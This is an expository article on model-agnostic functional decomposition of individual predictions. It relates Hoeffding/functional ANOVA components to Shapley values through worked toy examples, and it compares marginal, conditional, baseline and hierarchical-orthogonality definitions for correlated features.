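# Model-agnostic functional decomposition of individual predictions

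## What it means to split a prediction into main effects and interactions

A functional decomposition expresses a function of many variables as a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on only some of those variables. Statisticians have used such sums since the middle of the twentieth century to study how several inputs combine into one output. In machine learning, they help explain trained models because they separate what an input contributes by itself from what it contributes only together with other inputs.

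Here, a trained model is a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features, and returns one number, the prediction. *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, a textbook chapter on explaining single predictions, uses the example of a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack from a person's age, sex and smoking habits. A short formula for f would show how the risk depends on age, but if f is a neural network or a sum of several hundred decision trees, reading its internals rarely helps. The practical alternative is to query the model repeatedly, choosing an input and recording the output each time. A black-box model is a trained model that the analyst examines only through such queries.

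The decomposition writes the prediction as a constant, plus one function for each feature, plus one for each pair of features, and so on up to a function of all d features at once. For three features it reads

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

and for any number of features

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summed over all subsets S of the features,

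where x_S stands for the values of the features in S. Each f_S is a component. A component of one feature is a main effect. A component of two or more features is an interaction: what is left of their joint effect after subtracting the constant, the main effects and any smaller interactions among them. In the heart-attack model, the main effect of age is a curve over age, and the interaction of age and smoking is whatever extra risk (or relief) a particular combination of the two brings beyond the sum of their separate curves. The order of a component is the number of features in it.

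There are 2^d subsets of d features, so ten features give 1,024 components and thirty give more than a billion, too many to inspect. The decomposition is useful because most of them may be zero or close to it. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) hope that if the underlying function consists of low-dimensional pieces, the highest order of interaction will be far below d. An analyst can then see nearly the whole model by plotting the main effects as curves and the pairwise interactions as surfaces.

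### Why the equation alone does not fix the components

As it stands the equation has infinitely many solutions. One of them is useless but perfectly valid: put all of f into the component of order d and set every other component to zero. Less extreme solutions come from moving terms around. Take the function that Hiabu and colleagues use as their toy example,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂.

The natural reading is a main effect x₁, a main effect x₂ and an interaction 2·x₁·x₂. But for any two numbers α and β,

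2·x₁·x₂ = 2·(x₁ − α)·(x₂ − β) + 2β·x₁ + 2α·x₂ − 2αβ,

so one can shift the product by α and β and hand the remainder to the main effects and the constant. With α = β = −½ the main effects cancel completely:

f(x₁, x₂) = −½ + 2·(x₁ + ½)·(x₂ + ½).

Both versions of the function give the same output at every input, but one has a main effect for each feature and the other has none.

In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) work through this identity for a general linear model with a product term and show that the same problem arises in models fitted to real data. They trained generalized additive models, which are built as sums of low-order components, on several datasets. They then moved as much of each interaction as possible into the main effects without changing any prediction. The plots before and after differed widely and in some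 cases contradicted each other, so the effects in the original plots were accidents of the fitting procedure rather than facts about the data.

### The solution for independent features

If the features are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others, one extra condition makes the decomposition unique. Every component except the constant must average to zero over each of its own features, whatever values its other features take. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) states this condition for inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, where the integral of each non-constant component over each of its variables must be zero. Correlated features make the problem considerably more complicated.

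To see why this leaves exactly one solution, pick a subset S, hold the features in S at their values in x, and average f over all the others. Every component that contains a feature outside S averages to zero and drops out. What survives is the sum of the components whose features all lie inside S. This average has a name, the value function:

v(S) = the expected value of f when the features in S have their values from x and the remaining features vary at random.

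The remaining features take their values from what recent papers such as *GRANITE* (2026) call the reference distribution. Anyone who can query the model can estimate v(S) by fixing the features in S, drawing the others many times from this distribution, and averaging the outputs.

Since v(S) equals the sum of all components inside S, one can solve for the components one order at a time. With v(1) short for the value function when only x₁ is known, and v(∅) for the case in which no feature is known:

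f₀ = v(∅)

f₁(x₁) = v(1) − v(∅)

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

The last term in the formula for the pair has a plus sign because v(1) and v(2) both include the constant, so subtracting them removes it once too often. The same bookkeeping at every order produces an alternating sum known as Möbius inversion:

f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. A triple, for example, needs v for all three features, minus v for each pair, plus v for each single feature, minus v(∅). At no step was there a choice to make, and so the solution is unique once the reference distribution is given. Other ways of removing a feature lead to other decompositions. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, give formulas for a whole family of them, one for each choice of removal operation.

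The decomposition for independent variables goes back to Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), which studied certain averages over random samples. Sobol′ came to it through numerical integration and the analysis of computer simulations, and in his early papers (1969 to 1990) he called it a decomposition into summands of different dimensions. In *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products* (1994), Charles Stone studied how to approximate an unknown function by sums of functions of a few variables each. Giles Hooker developed the decomposition further in 2007. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) credits Stone and Hooker with extending it to dependent variables. The literature uses several names for more or less the same object, including Hoeffding decomposition, Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition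 and functional ANOVA (from "analysis of variance").

The zero-average condition also makes any two different components uncorrelated, because at least one of them contains a feature that the other lacks, and averaging over that feature first gives zero. The variance of the model's output is therefore the sum of the variances of the components, hence the name ANOVA (analysis of variance). If x₁ and x₂ in the toy function are independent and standardised, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, the components x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and 2·x₁·x₂ has variance 4. The interaction then accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 6. In the rewritten version with α = β = −½, the interaction accounts for all of it. More generally, the shifted product has variance 4·(1 + α² + β²), which is smallest when both shifts are zero. Lengerich and colleagues accordingly define a pure interaction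 as variance that no smaller set of features can represent.

It follows that the formula in which somebody happens to write a function is a poor guide to its interactions. Lengerich and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no features coded as 0 and 1. The logical AND of the two is just the product x₁·x₂, which looks like pure interaction, and OR looks like a different kind of interaction again. Let z be +1 when the features differ and −1 when they agree, and let all four combinations be equally likely. Then

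AND = ¼ + ½·(x₁ − ½) + ½·(x₂ − ½) − ¼·z

OR = ¾ + ½·(x₁ − ½) + ½·(x₂ − ½) + ¼·z

The main effects are identical, and the interactions have the same size and opposite signs. Sobol′ gives a numerical example in which f is a product of eight factors, each depending on a different variable. The main effects still account for about 78% of the variance: 32.9% for each of the two influential variables and 2.1% for each of the other six. Each factor averages 1 rather than 0, so their product contains substantial main effects.

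### One prediction, worked through

With independent standardised features, the toy function's prediction at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7 is 1 − 0.7 + 2·1·(−0.7) = −1.1. If x₂ is unknown, we average over it. Its mean is 0, so both terms that contain it vanish, leaving v(1) = x₁ = 1. Similarly, v(2) = −0.7, and v(∅) = 0 when neither feature is known.

| Known features | Value function | Component |
| --- | --- | --- |
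| none | 0 | f₀ = 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | f₁ = 1 − 0 = 1 |
| x₂ | −0.7 | f₂ = −0.7 − 0 = −0.7 |
| x₁ and x₂ | −1.1 | f₁₂ = −1.1 − 1 + 0.7 + 0 = −1.4 |

The components 0, 1, −0.7 and −1.4 add up to the prediction, −1.1, as they must. The feature x₁ alone raises this prediction by 1, x₂ alone lowers it by 0.7, and their combination lowers it by a further 1.4, a larger effect than either feature has alone. However, a set of numbers can add up to the prediction without being the right decomposition. The rewritten version of the function gives −0.5, 0, 0 and −0.6 at the same input, which also add up to −1.1.

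Most current explanations of single predictions are less detailed than this table and give only one number per feature. Many are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, suppose the features become known one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature becomes known, taken over all possible orders.

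With two features, there are two orders. If x₁ is added first, v goes from 0 to 1, a change of 1. If it is added second, v goes from −0.7 to −1.1, a change of −0.4. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average, 0.3. For x₂, the changes are −0.7 and −2.1, which average to −1.4. The two scores sum to −1.1, the difference between the prediction and the constant. The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that has this property, treats interchangeable features equally, gives a score of zero to features that never change v, and is additive across models.

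The scores also follow directly from the components. As Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, recall from the game theory literature, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction in which it takes part:

Shapley value of feature i = Σ f_S(x_S) / |S|, summed over all subsets S that contain i.

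For x₁ this is 1 + (−1.4)/2 = 0.3, as before. The Shapley values do not determine the components. The function 0.3·x₁ + 2·x₂ has no interaction, yet at the same input it produces the same prediction, −1.1, and the same Shapley values, 0.3 and −1.4. An analyst who saw only the Shapley values could not tell the two models apart, although the interaction is the largest component of the toy function's prediction.

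The two dominant methods for explaining single predictions are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the original model's outputs near the input and returns the simple model's coefficients, one per feature. Standard SHAP returns exact or approximate Shapley values, also one per feature.

### The claimed gap

An instance-level method explains the prediction for one input, such as one patient's risk score, rather than the model's behaviour over a population. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs at inputs the analyst chooses, so it works equally well on a neural network, a tree ensemble or a program whose source code is unavailable. A model-specific method relies on the internal structure of one class of models. TreeSHAP is model-specific because it computes Shapley values quickly by following the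 branches of decision trees. Methods that read a neural network's gradients are also model-specific. Fumagalli and colleagues classify them that way too, although they call the networks black boxes. In the stricter sense of "black box" used above, a method that needs gradients does not treat the network as one.

*STRIDE* (Ko, 2025), which introduces a decomposition method of the same name, argues that the field lacked a method of functional decomposition that was "model-agnostic, instance-specific, and computationally efficient". LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods reduce the effect of a feature to a single number. Earlier functional decompositions return whole functions, but Ko describes them as "largely restricted to global-only analysis" or to specific model classes.

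Ko supports this with a short review of four earlier lines of work. Ko describes the work of Durrande and colleagues as applied mainly to surrogate models such as Gaussian processes (a family of smooth statistical models), and Da Veiga's as a set of summaries for a whole population. Ko calls the algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues "model-specific, tailored to tree ensembles", and lists the paper by Hiabu and colleagues as a further attempt to unify local and global explanations, without naming any shortcoming in it.

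Two of the cited papers describe their methods as more widely applicable than that. Lengerich and colleagues compute their decomposition from trees, but they add that the algorithm could in principle handle any function after fitting a piecewise-constant approximation to it. Hiabu and colleagues write that their decomposition applies in principle to any machine learning model, but that exact calculation is feasible only when the model is built from low-order pieces. Both definitions cover every model, and the practical limit is the amount of computation or its accuracy. Ko's claim therefore depends mostly on the word "efficient", and it is less clear what the charge of "global-only" analysis means.

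The claim therefore needs testing one property at a time. "Instance-specific" comes first because the four numbers in the table above explain a single prediction, and they were obtained just by evaluating a decomposition of the whole function at one input.

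## How a decomposition of the whole function relates to one prediction

Two methods give the four components in the toy function's table, which are 0, 1, −0.7 and −1.4. The first derives the components as functions, which for independent standardised features are 0, x₁, x₂ and 2·x₁·x₂, and then substitutes x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7. The second estimates v(∅), v(1), v(2) and v(1, 2) at this input alone and applies Möbius inversion to the four numbers.

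### Why the numbers and the functions agree

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that decomposing the whole function and then evaluating its components at an input x gives the same result as decomposing the prediction at x directly. They treat the value function at x as a cooperative game in which the features are the players and v(S) is the payoff of the group S. Möbius inversion of this game returns, for every S, the component f_S evaluated at x. This holds because each component is a finite sum of functions with plus and minus signs, so inserting x before adding them up gives the same result as inserting it afterwards. The equality is exact and does not require independent features or a simple model. In practice, all the error comes from estimating the averages v(S).

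Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, ask more generally which value functions lead to a functional decomposition. The value function must equal the prediction f(x) when all features are known, and v(S) may depend on x only through the features in S, a property they call subset-compliance. Under these two conditions, Möbius inversion produces components f_S that add up to f, each depending only on x_S. Bordt and von Luxburg call this decomposition the Shapley-GAM, where GAM stands for generalized additive model.

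The formula for f_S uses v(T) only for subsets T of S, so under subset-compliance f_S depends only on features in S. The components sum to f(x) because each v(T) appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, except for the v of the full feature set, which appears once and equals f(x).

Subset-compliance is easy to violate. Suppose an analyst wants to query the model only fairly close to x, and so replaces each absent feature with half its actual value instead of averaging over a reference distribution. For the toy function at (1, −0.7), Möbius inversion then gives −0.2, 0.15, −0.7 and −0.35, which add up to −1.1 as they should. But the supposed main effect of x₁, v(1) − v(∅), is now ½·x₁ + ½·x₁·x₂, which is not a main effect because it depends on x₂. At x₁ = 1, it is 0.15 when x₂ = −0.7 and 0.85 when x₂ = 0.7.

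Conversely, any functional decomposition with components g_S defines a value function, where v(S) is the sum of the components of all subsets of S. Bordt and von Luxburg show that Möbius inversion of this value function returns exactly the g_S. Functional decompositions and subset-compliant value functions therefore correspond one to one, even when the decomposition is unhelpful. The rewritten toy function, −½ + 2·(x₁ + ½)·(x₂ + ½), corresponds to the value function that sets absent features to −½. At (1, −0.7), this value function gives each feature a Shapley value of −0.3, whereas averaging over independent features gave 0.3 and −1.4. The theorems guarantee that the numbers and functions are consistent, but they don't determine which value function to use.

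### Where the equal split comes from

A feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction that includes it. This follows from how the components enter the value function. Since v(T) is the sum of the components of all subsets of T, the component f_S contributes nothing until every feature in S is known, and its full amount from then on. If the features become known in random order, all of f_S goes to whichever member of S comes last. Each of the |S| members is equally likely to be last, so each receives f_S/|S| on average. Summing these shares over all sets S that contain feature i gives its Shapley value.

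Bordt and von Luxburg trace the identity to 1997 work by Michel Grabisch, and note that it was rediscovered independently by Hiabu and colleagues and by Herren and Hahn in a 2022 paper. Each feature's share of an interaction depends only on the number of features in the group, so two features each get half of their interaction even if one only switches the other's effect on or off.

Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which give explanations ranging in length from d Shapley values to 2^d components. They assign a number to every group of at most n features. A group of exactly n features is assigned its interaction, averaged over the possible sets of other features already known. Adding these terms to a shorter explanation would make the total wrong, so the definition corrects the values of the smaller groups, with coefficients from the Bernoulli numbers (1, −½, 1/6, 0, …). The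 n-Shapley values equal the ordinary Shapley values when n = 1. For n = d, they are the Shapley-GAM at x, which *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also describes as the exact additive decomposition of the value function.

A function that Fumagalli and colleagues use as an illustration shows what happens in between:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃

With independent standardised features, each term is its own component. At x = (1, 1, 1), every term equals 1 and the prediction is 5. The n-Shapley values are as follows.

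| Group | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | | 1.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | | | 1 |

Every column adds up to 5, apart from rounding. At n = 2, each pair's value includes half of the three-way interaction, and each single feature's value is reduced by a sixth of it, which keeps the total at 5. An analyst who stopped at pairs would report an interaction of 0.5 between x₁ and x₃, although the model has no pairwise component for those two features.

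### How much interaction classifiers contain

If the model has no component of order above n, there is nothing to redistribute. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the n-Shapley values are then exactly the components, provided that the value function draws absent features without regard to the known ones or that the features are independent. For a model without interactions, each feature's ordinary Shapley values therefore lie on its curve in the model. They tried this on California census data, training a GAM without interactions to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. They estimated the Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation based on queries. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

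To see how far ordinary models are from this ideal case, Bordt and von Luxburg computed complete Shapley-GAMs for four kinds of classifier: GAMs without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, random forests and k-nearest-neighbour models, which classify an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. The four datasets had 4 to 10 features each and ranged from 150 flowers to 152,149 census records. They compared each model's accuracy with its average degree of interaction, which is 1 for a GAM without interactions. The GAMs did fairly well on all four datasets, though on the more complex ones some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour models tended to be less accurate than the GAMs despite a very high degree of interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg suspect that many classifiers contain much more interaction than their accuracy requires,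 but they call the investigation preliminary.

Bordt and von Luxburg also list individual components of a prediction for the nearest-neighbour model on the commuting data. The largest main effect is 0.2505, two of the pairwise interactions are 0.0677 and −0.0581, and the interaction of all ten features is −0.0002. The components become small at high orders, but they remark that none of the decompositions they studied was sparse, which is some evidence against the hope that most components of a trained model will be zero.

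Small components are also hard to estimate accurately. One three-way interaction in this list was estimated at −0.0274 with 500 samples for each value of v, −0.0141 with 5,000, and −0.0079 with all 133,549 observations. The first estimate is more than three times as large in magnitude as the last. The largest main effect changed much less, from 0.2357 with 500 samples to 0.2505 with all observations.

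Part of the interaction in a classifier may come from the scale of its output. If a model adds up one curve per feature and then uses a nonlinear function to turn the sum into a probability, the probability has interactions even though the sum has none. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore recommend computing Shapley values before any final nonlinear step, and before rounding probabilities to a yes or no.

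### A main effect that disappears

Hiabu and colleagues use the toy function to show how much information a Shapley value can leave out. They keep the means at 0 and the variances at 1 but give x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.3. An absent feature takes values from its own distribution, whatever the value of the known feature, so v(1) = 1 and v(2) = −0.7 as before. But when neither feature is known, both vary together, so the average of 2·x₁·x₂ is 2·0.3 = 0.6. This raises v(∅) from 0 to 0.6, which changes every component.

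| At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.7 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0 | 0.6 |
| Main effect of x₁ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Main effect of x₂ | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Interaction | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | −1.4 | −1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0. Hiabu and colleagues call this "quite misleading", since x₁ affects the output. They argue that even if a plot of the Shapley values over many inputs revealed the effect, it would not correct the value for this input.

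Interactions alone are enough to produce the cancellation in this example, which the paper attributes to interactions combined with correlations. With independent features, the Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁·x₂, which is zero for every x₁ when x₂ = −1. The correlation of 0.3 only moves the cancellation to a different set of inputs.

### Three meanings of "instance-level"

The value 0.4 is not obviously the right answer for x₁ either. With x₂ held at −0.7, the toy function becomes −0.7 − 0.4·x₁, so a small increase in x₁ lowers the prediction. For the same feature at the same input, the main effect is positive, the Shapley value is zero and the slope is negative. All three are correct, but they are different things that people mean by an instance-level explanation.

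**Components read off at x.** The analyst decomposes the function once for the whole population, then evaluates the components at the instance's values. Two patients of the same age therefore have the same main effect of age, even if they differ in other features. For example, *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) estimates the components up to a chosen order. For each new instance, it splits each component's value equally among the features involved and adds up each feature's shares. Once the components are available, explaining another instance takes very little computation.

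Some numbers are **computed for x alone**. A feature's Shapley value is one of these because it depends on the values of all the other features too, so two patients of the same age can have different Shapley values for age. The faulty "main effects" from the half-value rule above are another example.

A slope describes **the behaviour of the function near x**, which LIME is meant to approximate. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes both LIME and Shapley values as attempts at a linear approximation near the instance. Bordt and von Luxburg, however, had argued that Shapley values contain no information about the neighbourhood of x. The toy function supports Bordt and von Luxburg, since its Shapley value for x₁ is 0 where the slope is −0.4.

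An example from Amoukou and Brunel themselves points the same way. Their model has independent features and switches between two formulas:

f(x) = a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂ if x₆ < 0

f(x) = a₃·x₃ + a₄·x₄ if x₆ > 0

For an instance with x₆ < 0, the prediction does not depend on x₃, but the Shapley value of x₃ is generally not zero. Amoukou and Brunel show that it is proportional to a₃·(x₃ − mean of x₃) and to the probability p that x₆ is positive.

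The components show why. While x₆ is unknown, the second formula might still apply, so x₃ has a main effect of p·a₃·(x₃ − mean of x₃). Once x₆ is known to be negative, the interaction of x₃ and x₆ exactly cancels that effect. The Shapley value includes the whole main effect but only half of the interaction, so half of the main effect remains. In the full list of components, everything involving x₃ adds up to zero, but the list still contains a main effect for a feature that the model ignores at this instance. Amoukou and Brunel hold that a sound local explanation should give such a feature nothing.

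Amoukou and Brunel find that LIME also struggles to identify the active features of this model. Its results depend on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses, and they vary between runs because LIME samples its inputs at random. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping instances with similar patterns of importance into regions and measuring each feature's importance within a region. This requires refitting a predictor without each feature in turn, and it yields importance scores rather than components.

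One can also decompose the function near x directly, by choosing a reference distribution concentrated there. Let the two features of the toy function vary independently around 1 and −0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and write u₁ and u₂ for the deviations. Then

f = −1.1 − 0.4·u₁ + 3·u₂ + 2·u₁·u₂,

and each term is a component. At x itself both deviations are zero, so the constant equals the whole prediction and every other component vanishes. A table of components at x would be useless here, and the information is all in the slopes. The interaction is also tiny. It accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in this neighbourhood, compared with two thirds over the whole population when the features are independent. Any smooth function looks more and more like a straight line or a flat plane as the neighbourhood shrinks, so an analyst interested in interactions has a good reason not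 to look too close to x.

### Is a complete local explanation already global?

Hiabu and colleagues claim that "a local interpretation that explicitly considers all interactions is a global interpretation." In their terms, a global interpretation gives each group of features S a function of x_S only, while in a local interpretation that function may depend on all of x.

By these definitions, the claim is correct for any subset-compliant value function. Each number in the complete list is then the value of some f_S, so two instances that agree on the features in S receive the same number for S. The list can stop at the highest order that the model contains, even if that is below d. Without subset-compliance, the claim fails. For example, the half-value rule gives a number for every possible interaction, but it assigns 0.15 to x₁ = 1 at one instance and 0.85 at another. The claim also fails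 for reference distributions centred on x, because they produce a proper functional decomposition that is different for every instance.

Even where the claim is correct, it applies to the rule that generates the explanations, not to any single list. The numbers 0.6, 0.4, −1.3 and −0.8 give only one point on each curve or surface. In the correlated example, the main effect of x₁ is x₁ − 0.6, which is 0.4 at x₁ = 1. The curve 0.4·x₁³ has the same value there. At x₁ = 0.5, however, the main effect is −0.1 and the other curve gives 0.05, so the first lowers the prediction and the second raises it. An analyst cannot tell from one number whether the effect is rising or falling, whether there is a threshold nearby, or at what value the sign changes.

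These omissions would matter in the bicycle-rental data that Hiabu and colleagues analyse. The main effect of the hour peaks at the morning and afternoon commuting times. The working-day feature has no main effect, but on working days its interaction with the hour raises predicted rentals in the morning and lowers them around noon and at night. The components for one working day at eight in the morning would include a positive interaction between the two features, but would not show that it turns negative a few hours later. To find that out, the analyst has to repeat the calculation at other hours, which amounts to drawing the curve.

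### What is left of the claimed gap

Ko's criticism that earlier decompositions were largely restricted to global analysis is fair for methods that only summarise a population, such as by giving a feature's share of the output variance, which has no value at a particular x. But it overlooks methods that produce component functions f_S, since each f_S can be evaluated at a single instance. The criticism would be stronger if "instance-specific" meant faithful to the model's behaviour near x, but it would then apply to every decomposition that averages over the whole population.

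A model-agnostic tool for single predictions also existed before Ko's paper. Bordt and von Luxburg released a Python package, now called nshap, with their 2022 paper. According to PyPI's *Welcome to the nshap Package!*, it works with any value function the user supplies and includes a model-agnostic one. It returns n-Shapley values up to n = d, and therefore all the components at x. But according to the documentation reproduced on uithub, the package evaluates v for all 2^d subsets, even if the user asks only for low orders, and in practice handles functions of up to about ten features. By default it estimates each v from 1,000 samples, so ten features require about a million model outputs for one explanation.

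Hiabu and colleagues avoid much of this computation for tree ensembles, but only by using the structure of the trees. So "instance-specific" adds little to Ko's claim. The unsolved problem had been to calculate the components of a black-box model with more than about ten features without excessive computation.

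## How the treatment of absent features changes the answer

The amount of computation needed depends partly on which components the analyst wants. There is one standard decomposition when the features are independent. If they are correlated, every subset-compliant value function still gives a valid decomposition, and several such functions are in common use. Most of them differ only in what they substitute for the features outside the subset S.

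The comparison uses the toy function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ at the same input as before, (1, −0.7), with standardised features and a correlation of 0.3. From here on, the features also follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, because some definitions depend on more than the correlation.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional values

The simplest choice is a baseline, a fixed point b whose values stand in for whatever is absent:

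v(S) = f(x_S, b_−S),

where −S means the features outside S. Each v(S) costs one query. No probability distribution enters the formula, so the components always exist and are unique once the analyst has picked b. With b at the averages, (0, 0), the toy function's components are 0, 1, −0.7 and −1.4, in the order constant, x₁, x₂, interaction. They depend heavily on b, though. By the closed forms that Fumagalli and colleagues derive, the main effect of x₁ is (1 + 2·b₂)·(x₁ − b₁). With b at (1, 1), x₁ already has its baseline value and gets nothing, the constant is 4, and x₂ has a main effect of −5.1.

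Marginal averaging draws the absent features from the population without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_−S)],

with a capital X for values that vary at random. In practice the absent values come from random rows of the dataset. Kernel SHAP does this by default, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, and it is also the rule that gave the toy function the components 0.6, 0.4, −1.3 and −0.8 earlier. Hiabu and colleagues prove that it leads to exactly one decomposition, whatever the correlations. Their condition is that, for every group S, the components involving at least one member of S must add up to zero after averaging over the joint distribution of S. One practical attraction is that an analyst can remove a protected feature such as gender by deleting every component that contains it. What remains is the original model averaged over gender.

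Taking the absent features from a random row preserves the correlations among them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that breaks these correlations too, by drawing each absent feature separately. For the toy function, this lowers the constant from 0.6 to 0 and returns the other terms to 1, −0.7 and −1.4. The analysts in the study rated this variant the clearest, even though it produces more implausible inputs than ordinary marginal averaging.

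Conditional averaging uses only cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

When x₁ = 1, the average of x₂ is 0.3 rather than 0, so v(1) = 1 + 0.3 + 2·0.3 = 1.9. When x₂ = −0.7, the average of x₁ is −0.21, so v(2) = −0.21 − 0.7 + 2·(−0.21)·(−0.7) = −0.616. Möbius inversion then gives the components 0.6, 1.3, −1.216 and −1.784. The components exist whenever the averages do, and the distribution of the data determines them uniquely. Querying the model cannot reveal that distribution, so the analyst has to estimate it from data for every subset S, and errors in the estimate carry over into the explanation.

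Fumagalli and colleagues show that conditional and marginal components are equal if the features are independent. They also show that if the model is linear, marginal components equal baseline components when the baseline b is set to the feature averages, even if the features are correlated.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

It is also possible to skip the value function and place a condition on the components themselves. Hierarchical orthogonality requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. For the pair, this means that f₁₂ must average to zero among cases with the same x₁, for every value of x₁, and likewise for x₂. According to Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, the principle already appears in Stone's 1994 paper, Huang made it explicit in 1998, and Hooker restated it in 2007 as an optimisation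 problem:

minimise E[(f(X) − Σ f_S(X_S))²]

subject to E[f_S(X_S)·g_T(X_T)] = 0 for every strict subset T of S and every function g_T.

With independent features, this reduces to the usual decomposition. With correlated features, it allows the main effects of x₁ and x₂ to be correlated, because neither feature set contains the other.

To find the components of the toy function, average both sides of the decomposition over cases with the same x₁. The interaction drops out and the constant is 0.6, which leaves

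f₁(x₁) + E[f₂(X₂) | x₁] = E[f(X) | x₁] − 0.6 = 1.3·x₁ + 0.6·(x₁² − 1).

The same equation holds with the two features swapped. Since the right-hand side has a linear and a squared term, try f₁ = a·x₁ + b·(x₁² − 1), and the same for f₂. For these Gaussian features, the average of x₂ given x₁ is 0.3·x₁ and the average of x₂² − 1 is 0.09·(x₁² − 1). Substituting gives 1.3·a = 1.3 and 1.09·b = 0.6, so a = 1 and b ≈ 0.550. At the input,

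f₁ = 1 + 0.550·(1 − 1) = 1

f₂ = −0.7 + 0.550·(0.49 − 1) = −0.981

f₁₂ = −1.1 − 0.6 − 1 + 0.981 = −1.719

The squared term appears because x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁. The product x₁·x₂ therefore tends to be positive and large when x₁ is far from zero in either direction. Someone who knows only x₁ can predict this part of the product, so it belongs to the main effect of x₁.

For functions without such a form, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, solve the pair of equations by alternating between them. They estimate f₁ while ignoring f₂, subtract that estimate from the output to estimate f₂, then subtract the estimate of f₂ from the output to re-estimate f₁, and repeat. For the toy function, the estimated main effect of x₁ at this input starts at the conditional value of 1.3, then falls to 1.027 and then to 1.002.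 The procedure converges as long as neither feature is a function of the other.

Chastaing and colleagues test their method on x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ with correlated features, and give the main effects as x₁ and x₂, overlooking the squared terms. The remaining interaction, the product minus its mean, does not average to zero given x₁, as their condition requires. Their algorithm estimated the interaction's share of the variance at 0.17, compared with 0.22 by hand, and they attributed the gap to estimation error. But subtracting the best multiple of x₁² + x₂² from the product lowers the hand calculation to about 0.17, so the algorithm's estimate was probably right.

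Existence and uniqueness are harder to prove for this definition than for the others. Chastaing and colleagues prove both under the condition that, for every split of the features into two groups, the joint density is everywhere at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. Any density that stays between two positive bounds meets this condition, but a correlated Gaussian does not. For two standard Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.3, the joint density at (3, −3) is about 2% of what it would be under independence, and this ratio falls towards zero further out in that direction.

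*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions that do cover this case. First, no group of features may determine another, which rules out, for example, a dataset that contains both a total and all of its parts. Second, the dependence must be weak enough that a certain matrix is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). The matrix has a row and a column for each subset of features. Its diagonal entries are 1, and each other entry is minus the largest correlation that functions of the two subsets can have, apart from what the subsets share. For two Gaussian features with correlation 0.3, the only non-zero entries off the diagonal are −0.3 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.7. Two Gaussian features meet this second condition at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

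### The four answers side by side

| Definition | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction | Sum | Shapley value of x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline at (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| Marginal | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.6 | 1.3 | −1.216 | −1.784 | −1.1 | 0.408 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 0.6 | 1 | −0.981 | −1.719 | −1.1 | 0.140 |

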